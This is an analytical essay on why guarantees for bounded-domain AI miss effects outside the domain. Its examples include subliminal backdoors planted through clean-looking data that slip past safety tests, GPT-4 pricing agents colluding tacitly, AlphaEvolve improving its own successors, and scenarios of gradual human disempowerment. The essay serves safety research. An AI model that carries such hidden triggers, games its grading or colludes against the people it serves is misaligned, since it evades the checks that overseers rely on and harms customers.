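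*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model can acquire a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on a particular cue, from training data that never shows the behaviour. The researchers instructed a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael. This produced 5,000 "poisoned" examples, none of which contained a German word. The same model, without the instruction, wrote "clean" examples for users with other names or no name. Student models trained only on the poisoned examples never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean examples to the same 5,000, the students answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

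Extra training time does not explain the result. Clarke and colleagues trained a student on the poisoned examples alone for as many steps as the largest mixture had needed, and it still produced no German. Even twenty times as many poisoned examples gave at most 4%. They found the same pattern in experiments with no hidden signal in the data:

| Behaviour when the trigger is present | Poisoned data alone | Mixed with clean data |
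|---|---|---|
| Answers in German after training on number lists | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writes like a 19th-century person after training on obsolete bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Gives misaligned answers after training on examples of cheating | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Misreads marked digits as a 7 (a small image classifier) | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The experiment on cheating is the most relevant to safety. In the poisoned examples, an assistant was instructed to game the way its work was graded, and did so. Developers use such instructions so that a model associates the bad behaviour with the instruction and behaves well without it. The clean examples were ordinary answers under an ordinary instruction. Training on the mixture raised the rate of misaligned answers only under the instruction to game the grading. Under the ordinary instruction, the rate stayed about the same as in the untrained model, so a safety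 test that used only ordinary instructions would have missed the change.

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned data, Michael's name always appears together with the task of continuing numbers, so training cannot separate the two and links German mostly to the task. The clean data contain the task without German, which leaves the name as the likelier cause. Their formula for the share of the trait that the student picks up is

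L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀)),

where nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L ≈ 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 0.76. The researchers chose those constants to illustrate the shape of the curve, so the closeness to the measured 72% means little. The formula also fails to explain why another small model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned German from the poisoned lists alone once there were about 50,000 of them.

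If the example laboratory sold records of its experiments as training data, its dispatch desk could read every record, and even train a model on the whole set and test it. Both checks might find nothing, because the effect depends on what the buyer adds. Removing the names eliminated the German answers in all nine settings that Clarke and colleagues tried, and they propose standardising any features that identify the source of the data, though they have not tested this. But the desk could not simply delete the trigger, because a feature is a trigger only by contrast with other data. If every record from this laboratory uses the same unusual date format, the format distinguishes nothing until a buyer mixes the records with somebody else's.

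The evidence is still limited. Apart from the image classifier, the experiments involved two small language models and deliberately poisoned data, and almost all of them used a form of training that adjusts only a few added weights. Clean data also do not always have this effect. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier study of subliminal learning in which replacing a quarter of the data with data from an unbiased teacher almost eliminated the trait. In their own German experiment, using general instructions as the clean data, instead of number lists, had no effect. A buyer would have to test a given mixture to know whether it is safe.

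Later work makes the problem look broader. Clarke and colleagues report that other researchers have used subliminal learning to pass on skills, backdoors and a tendency to cheat, and that filtering data by content has proved an unreliable defence. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues also found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

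Engineers have a standard way to reason about combinations of components. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend splitting a large proof into proofs about each component, joined by contracts that specify what can be assumed about the other components. A contract for a dataset would have to limit what the buyer mixes it with. The laboratory can write that condition on the label, but it can't verify that the buyer will comply before the data leave.

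### Put to another purpose

Some outputs have no settled purpose when they leave the AI system's domain. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had found an unfamiliar enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. 张 (2026) describes the search in *总编辑圈点丨人类仅给出高层检索方向，AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统*, published in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. It started from a single prompt asking for interesting new reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 Claude agents worked in parallel for 21 hours and narrowed almost 200,000 of these enzymes to about 3,500 candidate systems and then to 20. One agent noticed a row of evenly spaced repeats in the DNA next to an odd enzyme. It compared the enzyme with known families, searched the literature and passed the system to human scientists for review.

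The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues) reports that the repeats are highly active during infection and appear as separate pieces of RNA, which suggests that the RNAs direct the enzyme to something, though nobody knew what. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reported at the end of September that the company's experts did not know what the system does, and the summary of *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026) still described the function as unknown after an edit on 28 October. Credit for the discovery is also disputed. According to *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The Irish Times, 2026), an expert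 at the University of Copenhagen said the finding matched work that his team had been sharing with Claude.

The search was not a guaranteed-safe deployment, and nobody has reported any danger from the enzyme. It is still a useful case for asking what a safety specification could have required, because it is a real design-like output from AI agents. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that in automated medical research the specification could limit how potently any identified molecule may cause disease. That would be a good rule for a candidate drug with a known target, but a system whose function nobody knows has no measured potency to compare with the limit.

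A more cautious specification could block every molecule of unknown function, but this overapproximation would block the uncharacterised systems that the search was meant to find. Screening the genetic sequence against a list of known dangers would be less restrictive, but such a list is little help in judging a new family of enzymes.

A rule about molecules may also miss what the agents contributed. The DNA already existed in viruses and in the databases that the agents searched. The agents advised that this one cluster of related proteins, out of 1.9 billion, deserved attention. Under a specification that compares the world before and after the output, the only change will be that scientists now know where to look, because the output added no new molecule.

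The specification could have controlled how people handled the candidates. For instance, it could have required that people review each candidate, that only a contained laboratory make the molecules, and that the company publish nothing until its scientists had tested for certain hazards. A verifier can check compliance with such rules without knowing what the enzyme does. The rules offer protection only until publication, after which other laboratories can use the sequence as they like.

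The history of the field suggests that this is when the important uses appear. Anthropic gives three examples in its announcement. Bacteria use restriction enzymes to destroy the DNA of invading viruses, and biologists turned them into tools for splicing genes. An enzyme from a bacterium in a Yellowstone hot spring became the basis of PCR, the method of copying DNA behind many medical tests. CRISPR was at first known only as an odd pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA. That pattern was first reported in 1987, and about 25 years passed before scientists used CRISPR to cut DNA at chosen places. A specification that mentioned gene editing with CRISPR would have made no sense to anyone in 1987.

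These examples are all success stories that Anthropic picked to explain why the search was worth doing, so they are weak evidence about harm. They are better evidence of how hard it is to foresee a molecule's uses, because each eventual use depended on ideas that did not exist when somebody first described the molecule.

### Findings and the library of formal facts

A finding can affect the world without any material or design leaving the laboratory. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI agent that seems to have almost no way to affect anything, because it would interact only with a theorem prover, a program that checks formal proofs, and could only add to a library of formal facts. They propose using it to automate the expert labour of verification. They argue that it would never face "any actions that would meaningfully influence the real world". It would also have little information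 about anything beyond mathematics and computer science, which would limit its potential to seek power.

An agent that can only submit proofs to a library cannot directly open a valve or send an email. But the library exists to be read, and once people act on what they read, the facts in it can have effects outside. Most of these effects would be welcome, such as an engineer using a theorem to verify a reactor's controls.

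The cryptographic weaknesses show how large such effects can be. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was running a guaranteed-safe system when its researchers found them, so no safety guarantee failed. But the weaknesses are facts about mathematics, and the news of them had consequences without anyone reporting an attack. American agencies issued warnings, and the two companies set new migration dates. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reports that eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, also urged organisations to change their encryption as soon as possible.

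A theorem prover checks only whether a proof is correct, so it would not stop a correct proof that some encryption method is weak. Forbidding the agent to work on cryptography might not prevent such a finding either, because much of cryptography rests on ordinary number theory, and it isn't always clear in advance which theorem will matter. It is safer for people to review new results before the library releases them.

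The companies did something similar manually. They told the US government about the findings and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery, and they are adding safeguards meant to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

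Matishak and Martin report that only days earlier, Anthropic had published research on possible attacks on lattice cryptography, a branch of the newer methods, after sharing the results with outside cryptographers and the government. The company believed the results had no practical consequences for today's systems, but they lowered its long-term confidence in some of the mathematics. The joint statement describes the unpublished weaknesses as unrelated to this work. Both findings were about the mathematics of encryption, and a proof checker would have handled them the same way. Deciding which to publish required knowing which systems use the mathematics, how soon an attack might become practical and how quickly the systems' owners could replace it.

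The discovery had effects even though the details were withheld. Ma reports that the announcements increased concern that the threat to today's encryption had already arrived, and Cloudflare's chief executive, who had been briefed, told organisations not to ignore it. The agencies may have wanted this, since people replace their encryption faster when they are worried. Announcing that weaknesses exist could also encourage others to look for them. The companies point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research, so restricting access protects people only until someone else makes the same discovery.

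## Prices, demand and effects that return to the domain

The example laboratory can affect the world outside it even if everything it ships is harmless. It buys sugar, sells enzyme and publishes a price list, and farmers, rival manufacturers and customers respond by changing what they grow, make and buy. An inspector could not find these effects by testing a drum of enzyme, because its contents do not cause them.

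### How a purchase affects land elsewhere

Suppose the laboratory's purchases add 1% to the demand for sugar in its region. The price rises until farmers grow enough extra, and other buyers give up enough, to supply the laboratory. Economists measure such responses by elasticity, the percentage change in a quantity when the price changes by 1%. If the elasticity is 0.3 for growers and 0.2 for other buyers (ignoring the minus sign), the price has to rise by

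1% / (0.3 + 0.2) = 2%.

Growers then produce 0.6% more and other buyers use 0.4% less. So 60% of the laboratory's sugar comes from new production, some of it perhaps on newly cleared land.

That 60% is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2), whatever the size of the purchase. A laboratory that bought a hundredth as much would raise the price by only 0.02%, but 60% of its sugar would still come from new production. A small company can therefore have almost no effect on the price and still cause as much clearing per tonne as a large one.

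### Corn ethanol

American corn ethanol is a well-studied case of this effect, though only an analogy, since people made the decisions and a government mandate created much of the demand. Ethanol was estimated to produce about 20% less greenhouse gas than petrol because corn absorbs carbon dioxide as it grows. But when distillers buy corn, its price rises, and farmers elsewhere may plough up forest or grassland to replace it. *Use of U.S. Croplands for Biofuels Increases Greenhouse Gases* (Searchinger, Heimlich and colleagues, 2008) used a worldwide agricultural model to add the carbon released by this clearing. It found that corn ethanol nearly doubled emissions over 30 years and kept them higher than petrol's for 167 years.

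The two figures fit together if one treats the clearing as a single release at the start. Let G be the emissions from a year's petrol. Ethanol without the clearing emits 0.8G a year, a saving of 0.2G. If 167 years of savings are needed to make up for the clearing, the clearing must have released about 167 × 0.2G = 33.4G. Over 30 years ethanol then emits

30 × 0.8G + 33.4G = 57.4G,

against 30G for petrol, or about 1.9 times as much. Over 200 years it emits 193.4G against 200G, a small saving. A specification that required ethanol to emit less than petrol would therefore fail over 30 years and pass over 200. Someone has to choose the period, and no measurement can settle the choice.

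Congress had already provided for such effects in the Energy Independence and Security Act of December 2007, which defined a fuel's life-cycle emissions to include significant indirect emissions, such as those from changes in land use. The act required life-cycle emissions from ethanol made in new plants to be at least 20% lower than those from petrol, but it exempted plants that already existed or were under construction. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to estimate the indirect emissions. In 2010 it calculated that corn ethanol from an efficient new plant would emit 21% less than petrol, which met the requirement by one percentage point.

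Most later estimates of emissions from the clearing have been much lower than the 2008 one. Petrol emits about 93 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule of energy, and Searchinger and colleagues' result implies a little over 100 grams per megajoule for the clearing alone. California's regulator adopted a figure of 30 grams in 2009 and reduced it to 19.8 in 2015.

Lark, Hendricks and colleagues (2022), in *Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard*, reopened the dispute with data from after the mandate took effect. They estimated that the mandate raised maize prices by about 30% and expanded American cropland by 2.1 million hectares between 2008 and 2016. Emissions from clearing land within the United States came to at least 38.7 grams per megajoule, which probably made corn ethanol's total emissions at least 24% higher than petrol's.

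In *Inconsistencies in domestic land use change study*, Falconi and colleagues (2022) objected that this estimate was higher than the established models' estimates for domestic clearing, which are typically within a factor of two of each other. They also disputed Lark and colleagues' scenario without the mandate, in which the projected maize price was below American farmers' cost of growing the crop in 8 of 11 years. The analysis also covered only three crops, whereas the established models simulate whole economies. In their *Reply to Falconi et al.* (2022), Lark and colleagues stood by their price analysis and defended the use of empirical methods.

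The established models also have limits. *Land-use change and greenhouse gas emissions from corn and cellulosic ethanol* acknowledges that results from one of them, GTAP, do not separate the land that ethanol crops occupy from the land that farmers clear as a result.

Regulators make such estimates usable by assigning each type of fuel a fixed number of grams of emissions. This turns an outcome specification into an output specification, since a producer can add up its emissions without modelling world agriculture. *The social inefficiency of regulating indirect land use change due to biofuels* simulated the effects of different numbers under a national American fuel standard. By 2027, a standard that ignored indirect emissions reduced corn ethanol from 57 billion to 19 billion litres. Counting them eliminated nearly all of the rest, whether the number came from California, the EPA or Searchinger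 and colleagues. But the choice of number made a large difference to other crops. California's numbers increased ethanol from energy crops by 8 billion litres, while Searchinger and colleagues' numbers reduced ethanol from perennial grasses by 27 billion.

The laboratory could adopt a similar charge for each tonne of sugar, and its verifier would only have to multiply the charge by the number of tonnes. Almost all the uncertainty would lie in the charge, which would be revised from time to time even if nothing in the laboratory had changed. That is a serious weakness in a guarantee, but leaving out market effects amounts to setting the charge at zero, and none of the estimates for corn ethanol supports a charge of zero.

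The ethanol case also involved an enormous quantity of one crop on scarce land, so it probably overstates the effect an enzyme maker would have. Market effects can also be beneficial. A cheap enzyme might let people wash clothes in colder water, and a specification that included only the cleared land would leave out the energy saved.

### When prices feed back into a grid

Some market effects return to the domain that caused them. These effects can push the inputs outside the set the proof allows for, even if every component works as designed.

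Electricity pricing is a good example because power grids are among the settings that advocates of guaranteed safe AI recommend. *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) studies what happens when households and businesses pay a price that follows the wholesale price, which in most American regions changes every five minutes. The model contains no AI. The grid operator knows what generation costs but not how much customers value electricity. In the simplest version, the operator assumes that demand in the next interval will equal demand in the last one, and sets the price at the cost of generating one more unit at that level. Customers change their consumption in response, and the operator uses the new level to set the next price.

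Suppose the elasticity is 1 for producers and 0.8 for customers, and the price starts 10% too high. Customers use 8% less than they would at the balanced price. The operator therefore sets the next price for a demand that is 8% too low, which makes the price 8% too low. Customers respond by using 6.4% more than the balanced amount, and the next price is 6.4% too high. Each round multiplies the deviation by −0.8. If the customers' elasticity is 1.2, each round multiplies it by −1.2:

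10, −8, 6.4, −5.1, …

10, −12, 14.4, −17.3, …

The deviation shrinks toward zero with a multiplier of −0.8, but with −1.2 it grows until something outside the model limits it, perhaps customers having nothing left to switch off.

Roozbehani and colleagues proved a general version, in which the market is stable if the ratio of the customers' elasticity to the producers' is below 1 at every price. This condition is not always necessary. In one of their examples the ratio reaches 2 and the market is still stable, because part of the demand does not respond to price. They showed this with a more general definition of elasticity.

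A stable market can still be volatile. The average swing from one interval to the next is provably at most C / (1 − r), where C depends on the size of the outside disturbances. That limit is 2C when r is 0.5, 10C when it is 0.9 and 100C when it is 0.99. As r approaches 1, small disturbances may cause very large swings.

Better forecasting seems to be a limited remedy. When the simulated operator combined demand from several past intervals, it could not stabilise the market from every starting point once r exceeded 1.05, although a market could stay stable near its balanced price for values of r up to about 3.

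A proof that the control room computes every price correctly would not establish whether the grid's demand will settle. That depends on r, which depends partly on the customers and may change after the proof is complete. Roozbehani and colleagues expected batteries and automatic appliances to raise r by making customers more responsive.

The operator can reduce this danger from inside the domain. It can keep most customers on fixed prices, because the danger is small when few people face the changing price. It can also pass on only part of each price change. If it passed on half, the multiplier of −1.2 would become −0.6 and the deviation would die out. A verifier can check each price against such a limit before it goes out, but choosing the limit requires some knowledge of how strongly customers respond. Damping price changes would also give customers less reason to save electricity when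 it is scarce.

The model leaves out overloaded power lines and limits on generators, and a real operator would use better forecasts and hold reserves. The model is therefore better evidence for the claim that a price can destabilise the system that sets it than for the claim that any particular grid is in danger.

### Learning from data that the system has changed

A similar loop occurs when an AI system learns from data that its outputs have influenced. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that charges an applicant a higher interest rate because it expects them to default, which makes default more likely. They call such predictions performative. The laboratory's AI would make performative predictions if it forecast demand for the enzyme, used the forecast to set the price and then retrained on the resulting sales.

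Let θ be the parameters of a predictive model and D(θ) the distribution of data that arises once the model is in use. The response of the world is ε-sensitive if, for every pair of parameters θ and θ′,

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the least amount of probability, weighted by how far it has to move, that would turn one distribution into the other. A small ε means that a small change in the model makes only a small difference to the world. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest expected error on the data that its own use produces. In symbols, with ℓ for the error (or loss),

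θ_PS = argmin_θ E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_PS).

Retraining a stable model on its new data returns the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Here γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves, and β is an upper limit on how fast its slope changes when the model or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the condition requires this multiplier to be below 1, as in the electricity market. They also showed that retraining can fail to converge if ε is any larger than γ/β.

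"Performative Prediction" gives an example in which a feature x is either 1 or −1 and a model predicts that an outcome has probability ½ + θx. The true probability is ½ + μx + εθx, where the last term is the effect of the prediction itself. Retraining changes θ to μ + εθ. If μ and ε are both 0.2 and θ starts at 0, the next values are 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and they approach 0.25. The model is stable at that value, but when its influence on the outcome is taken into account, the error is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.33. The model with this higher θ is more accurate because it pushes outcomes further towards its own predictions, which would be undesirable in a safety-critical system.

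A price can also be stable without being safe. The laboratory's pricing model might settle at a price that puts the only other supplier out of business, and retraining would not change that price.

Some systems have no stable model. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is above ½ and 1 whenever it is below. Retraining then alternates forever between predicting 0 and predicting 1. Even when a stable model exists, finding it can be PPAD-hard, which means computer scientists expect no efficient method to work in every case.

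Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoided both problems by letting the system choose at random among several models. They consider "no-regret" learning methods, whose average error over time becomes about as low as that of the best fixed model in hindsight. A random choice among the models these methods produce is approximately stable, no matter how the population responds. The result also applies when several systems influence the same data, and when populations respond to the whole history of past models.

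In the alternating example, the system could choose at random between a prediction just above ½ and one just below. Half the outcomes would then be 0 and half would be 1, and no fixed prediction would do noticeably better on those data. Retraining would no longer keep changing the predictions in response to their own effects, but the forecasts would be no more informative than a coin toss. The laboratory would also need to be safe under every model it might draw, because safety on average would not protect a vessel if the worst model were drawn.

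Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers with a guaranteed chance, say 95%, of including the right one. The guarantee normally assumes that new cases come from the same source as the test data. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, asked whether the guarantee can still hold once a system has changed its environment and settled down. They measured the environment's sensitivity by a number L, using the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee the required coverage in every such environment without sometimes giving a useless set that includes every possible answer.

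The proof compares two worlds. In one, the true rate of some event is always slightly higher than the prediction, say by one percentage point, and in the other it is always one point lower. Testing any single prediction gives nearly the same data in both worlds. But if a system keeps retraining, its prediction rises to 99% in the first world and falls to 1% in the second. A tester with limited data cannot reliably tell which world the system is in, and so cannot tell where its prediction will end up.

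When L is below 1, a guarantee is possible but requires about 1/(1 − L)² times as much data. The factor is 4 when L is 0.5, about 11 when it is 0.7 and 100 when it is 0.9. These are worst-case results, and engineers who know how their customers respond could need less data. But a guarantee for a bounded domain is meant to cover every situation the model allows, so the worst case matters unless someone can rule it out.

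### AlphaEvolve

An AI system's outputs can also help to build its successor. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a coding agent of that name, in which Gemini language models propose programs and automatic evaluators test and score them. Google has used its results in several parts of its computing business:

| Output | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| A rule for scheduling jobs in data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average |
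| A simpler arithmetic circuit for Google's AI chips, called TPUs | Google built it into a forthcoming chip |
| A faster way to divide up large matrix multiplications | Speeds up one core routine in Gemini by 23% and cuts Gemini's training time by 1% |
| Low-level instructions for graphics processors | Speeds up an implementation of FlashAttention, another common routine, by up to 32.5% |

Each of these tasks resembles a bounded domain, with an output that a machine can check. The chip circuit had to pass tests confirming that it still computed the right answers. But Google DeepMind also reports that the improvements helped train the language models that AlphaEvolve runs on. A specification for the scheduler might require that every job runs and no machine is overloaded. The scheduler could fully meet that specification and still free computers to train a more capable model.

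A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) called the agent a core component of the company's infrastructure and a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. In two days it found better rules for managing cached data, which had previously taken people months. Other companies now use it too, including Klarna, a payments firm, which doubled the training speed of one of its largest AI models. The agent has also improved a model that plans power flows in electricity grids, so that the model finds a workable plan in over 88% of cases, up from 14%. An output from one domain has therefore become part of another domain, which may need its own guarantee.

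The strength of the loop matters more than its existence. Suppose making training 1% more efficient leads, through a better successor, to a further gain of k%, then k²%, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − k)%, which is about 1.1% if k is 0.1 and 2% if k is 0.5. If k is 1 or more, the gains never shrink and the total grows without limit. Google DeepMind has not reported a value for k, and it would be hard to estimate, because researchers, chips and data also improve between one model and the next. The 1% cut in training time is small partly because the routine takes up only about a twentieth of the training, as the two percentages imply. The cut is therefore weak evidence of what happens when AI systems contribute to most of the work.

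An output specification, such as a check that a circuit multiplies correctly, works just as well when a new Gemini model proposes the circuit, but a guarantee about the behaviour of AlphaEvolve as a whole would have to be renewed with each new model. Neither would cover what people do with the models they can now train faster.

Researchers have begun to apply the theory of performative prediction to such cases. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) extends stability results to the retraining of language models, and *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) treats "self-evolving" language models as a feedback loop in which uncertainty passes from one version to the next. Both papers cover models that learn from data they have influenced, but AlphaEvolve also changes the hardware and the speed of training, which the basic theory does not model.

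### Many systems that each meet their specification

Twelve laboratories could each prove that they take no more than 10% of a river's flow and still drain it together. A regulator can prevent this by dividing the flow among them. Harm that arises from how separate systems respond to one another is harder to prevent, as experiments with pricing agents show.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two language models set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The agents could communicate only through the prices they set. The main experiment used GPT-4 and compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each.

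In this market, the demand formula gives a competitive price of about 1.47 times cost, at which neither firm could gain in a single round by changing its price alone. A monopolist owning both firms would charge about 1.92 times cost, selling about 23% less and earning about 51% more than at the competitive price. The agents charged more than the competitive price under both sets of instructions. Prices were higher when the instructions repeated the importance of profit than when they mentioned that undercutting a competitor increases sales. Under the profit-focused instructions, total profits came close to the monopoly level, and some prices exceeded the monopoly price.

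The agents' notes suggest that they kept prices high to avoid a price war. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether this concern affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to early rounds of every run, replaced one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war and let the market continue. Prices rose substantially. The agents also tended to respond to a competitor's price cut with cuts of their own that faded over several rounds, which is how economists expect colluding firms to discipline each other.

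An August 2026 update of the study found that the results also hold with GPT-5.2, when different pricing agents compete against each other, and when demand is noisy or unequal. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports a related experiment in which agents choosing how much to sell of several goods divided the market between them.

These were simulated markets with few firms, and real markets have new entrants, large customers and competition authorities. Still, the results are direct evidence that systems that look acceptable can produce a harmful result together. Both agents in the experiment could comply even if the laboratory's specification prohibited selling below cost, contacting a competitor and following an instruction to collude. Testing the agent alone would not reveal the problem, because an agent with no competitor is supposed to find the most profitable price. The laboratory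 could test its agent against copies of itself and other common models, but not against every agent that a competitor might use next year.

Some researchers think the same pattern could be catastrophic on a larger scale. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), Andrew Critch imagined a "production web" of highly automated companies that mostly trade with one another. Each company becomes better at producing what its trading partners want, any company that slows down loses out to competitors, and people lose the ability to understand or redirect the system. The companies gradually use up resources humans need to survive, such as farmland and drinking water, though none of them intends harm.

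*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues more broadly that incremental AI development could cause an existential catastrophe by eroding human influence over the economy, culture and the state. These institutions serve people partly because they depend on human workers, consumers and citizens. As AI replaces that participation, the institutions have less reason to respond to human needs. This could happen without a sudden technical advance or an AI system with hostile aims. Ammann, the director of ARIA's programme, co-wrote the paper.

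Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to Critch that AI systems that really served their owners would warn them of the danger and help them avoid it. On this view, a production web would be evidence that the individual systems were badly aligned. The reply is persuasive for systems that serve people's interests in general, but less so for systems confined to bounded domains, whose specifications may cover only a reactor or a price list. Such a system could meet its specification exactly with no information about farmland or drinking water. Even owners who received a warning might keep going, since slowing down alone would lose them business to competitors.

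*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people steadily lose influence. People who are losing their jobs and influence could vote for restrictions, strike or stop buying, any of which might slow the process before it became irreversible. Whether they would act in time is uncertain, particularly if each step looks harmless or profitable. The pricing experiments cannot settle that question, because the simulated customers could buy less but could not change the rules of the market.

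## The argument that a useful domain cannot be closed

A laboratory that bought nothing and sent nothing out could not poison a river or start a price war. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, gives the limiting case: a neural network is safe if people simply throw away all its outputs. It is also useless. The argument that every useful domain faces this trade-off has four premises:

1. A bounded deployment is worth having only if people outside use something it yields.
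2. Whatever people use outside has effects outside.
3. Some of those effects may be harms of the kind the guarantee was meant to exclude.
4. A guarantee covers only what its world model and specification mention.

Therefore, either the specification reaches into the open world, or the guarantee does not cover those harms.

Premises 3 and 4 are enough to make the argument about any one drum of enzyme that might make somebody ill. The argument includes premises 1 and 2 to show that developers cannot avoid the problem by choosing a better domain.

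### Benefits that stay inside

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues for premise 1 in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) by joking that anyone who only wants an object that does nothing dangerous could try a sponge.

But some benefits stay inside the domain. Suppose a company puts an AI in control of its enzyme factory, and serious accidents fall from four a decade to one. The factory's output and prices stay the same, and the people who benefit are its workers. Premise 1 is false for this deployment, and a guarantee about what happens inside the factory covers nearly everything the AI has changed.

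The objection does not apply to a laboratory that exists to design new enzymes. It also conflicts with the larger hopes for bounded AI. Dalrymple wanted a demonstration that would persuade governments and companies, and a successful demonstration is a finding that leaves the domain. Yudkowsky argues that developers who restrict their own AI to safe work do nothing to stop a competitor from building a dangerous one six months later. Anyone who wants bounded AI to reduce the risk from other AI systems needs it to have effects outside its domain.

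### Replacing what people already make

An AI's output may have effects without changing what would have happened anyway, for example if the AI makes the same enzyme that people used to make, in the same quantity and for the same customers. Worden similarly counts a self-driving taxi as safe if it can be expected to drive more safely than people do and nobody can sabotage it. A diagnostic system that outperforms doctors in the same circumstances may also be beneficial, although it will sometimes be wrong.

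If the replacement is identical, this objection leaves premise 2 true but unimportant. Identical replacements are rare, because companies usually adopt AI to make something better or cheaper. If automation lowers the enzyme's price by 10% and the price elasticity of demand is 1.5, sales rise by about 15%, and so does the expected harm if the risk per drum stays the same.

AI may also replace independent mistakes with shared ones. A single diagnostic program may make the same mistake in every hospital, whereas ten thousand doctors err in different ways. Worden expects any competent safety engineer to find a long list of such "Yes, but" arguments against each of his examples, many of them about how people behave.

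The comparison also sets a low standard. A factory that replaced human-made CFCs with identical AI-made ones in 1950 would have met it. So where the objection succeeds, it supports the claim that the AI has made nothing worse, without establishing that the product is safe.

### Familiar outputs

Premise 3 is only about what may happen, and for some outputs the possibility is remote. It has to be argued for each class separately:

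| Output | Is serious harm outside a realistic possibility? |
|---|---|
| An enzyme that customers have used in the same way for decades | Unlikely, if somebody would have noticed the harm |
| A new enzyme | Yes, until people have tested it |
| A design file | Yes, because recipients can copy and alter it |
| A price | Rarely in a large market, more often where there are only two or three sellers |
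| A mathematical proof | Rarely, though the recent weaknesses in encryption were also mathematical facts |

A clean record is good evidence, within limits that a short calculation can show. Suppose 30,000 drums of the old enzyme have gone out and none has done serious harm. If each drum had an independent risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance of such a record would be

(1 − 0.0001)³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ e⁻³ ≈ 0.05.

The record therefore rules out a higher risk than that with about 95% confidence. But sales of 10,000 drums called for a risk of one in a million, and establishing that would take a clean record of about three million drums.

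The calculation also assumes that people notice the harm. CFCs were used for more than forty years before people noticed the harm they caused. The objection to premise 3 therefore holds for old products in old uses whose harms would show quickly, but not for new designs, which have no record. Even where it holds, the assurance of safety comes from customers' experience and not from the proof.

### What a narrow guarantee is worth

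Premise 4 is close to a definition. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the world model as an account of how the AI system affects "the outside world". The phrase can mean the world outside the AI's computer, so a model of valves and vessels would qualify.

If anything, the premise is too generous. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a proof about how an AI will behave in the real world is probably impossible even in principle, because people may be wrong about how the world works. It gives the example of a proof, based on a computer's circuit diagram, that no program can change the contents of a certain memory cell. On some real chips, a program can change a cell's contents by rapidly reading the cells next to it, an attack called Rowhammer.

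A narrow guarantee may still be worth having, even if it covers little. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson uses the Perseverance rover's 2021 landing on Mars as an example. Engineers verified that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself or about a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software, so verifying the software leaves about 80% of the risk unaddressed.

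On the same figures, a proof that removed a fifth of the failures would lower the failure rate from 50% to about 40%, saving one mission in ten. Dickson agrees that verifying code is worthwhile, particularly as AI systems may soon run power plants and water treatment works.

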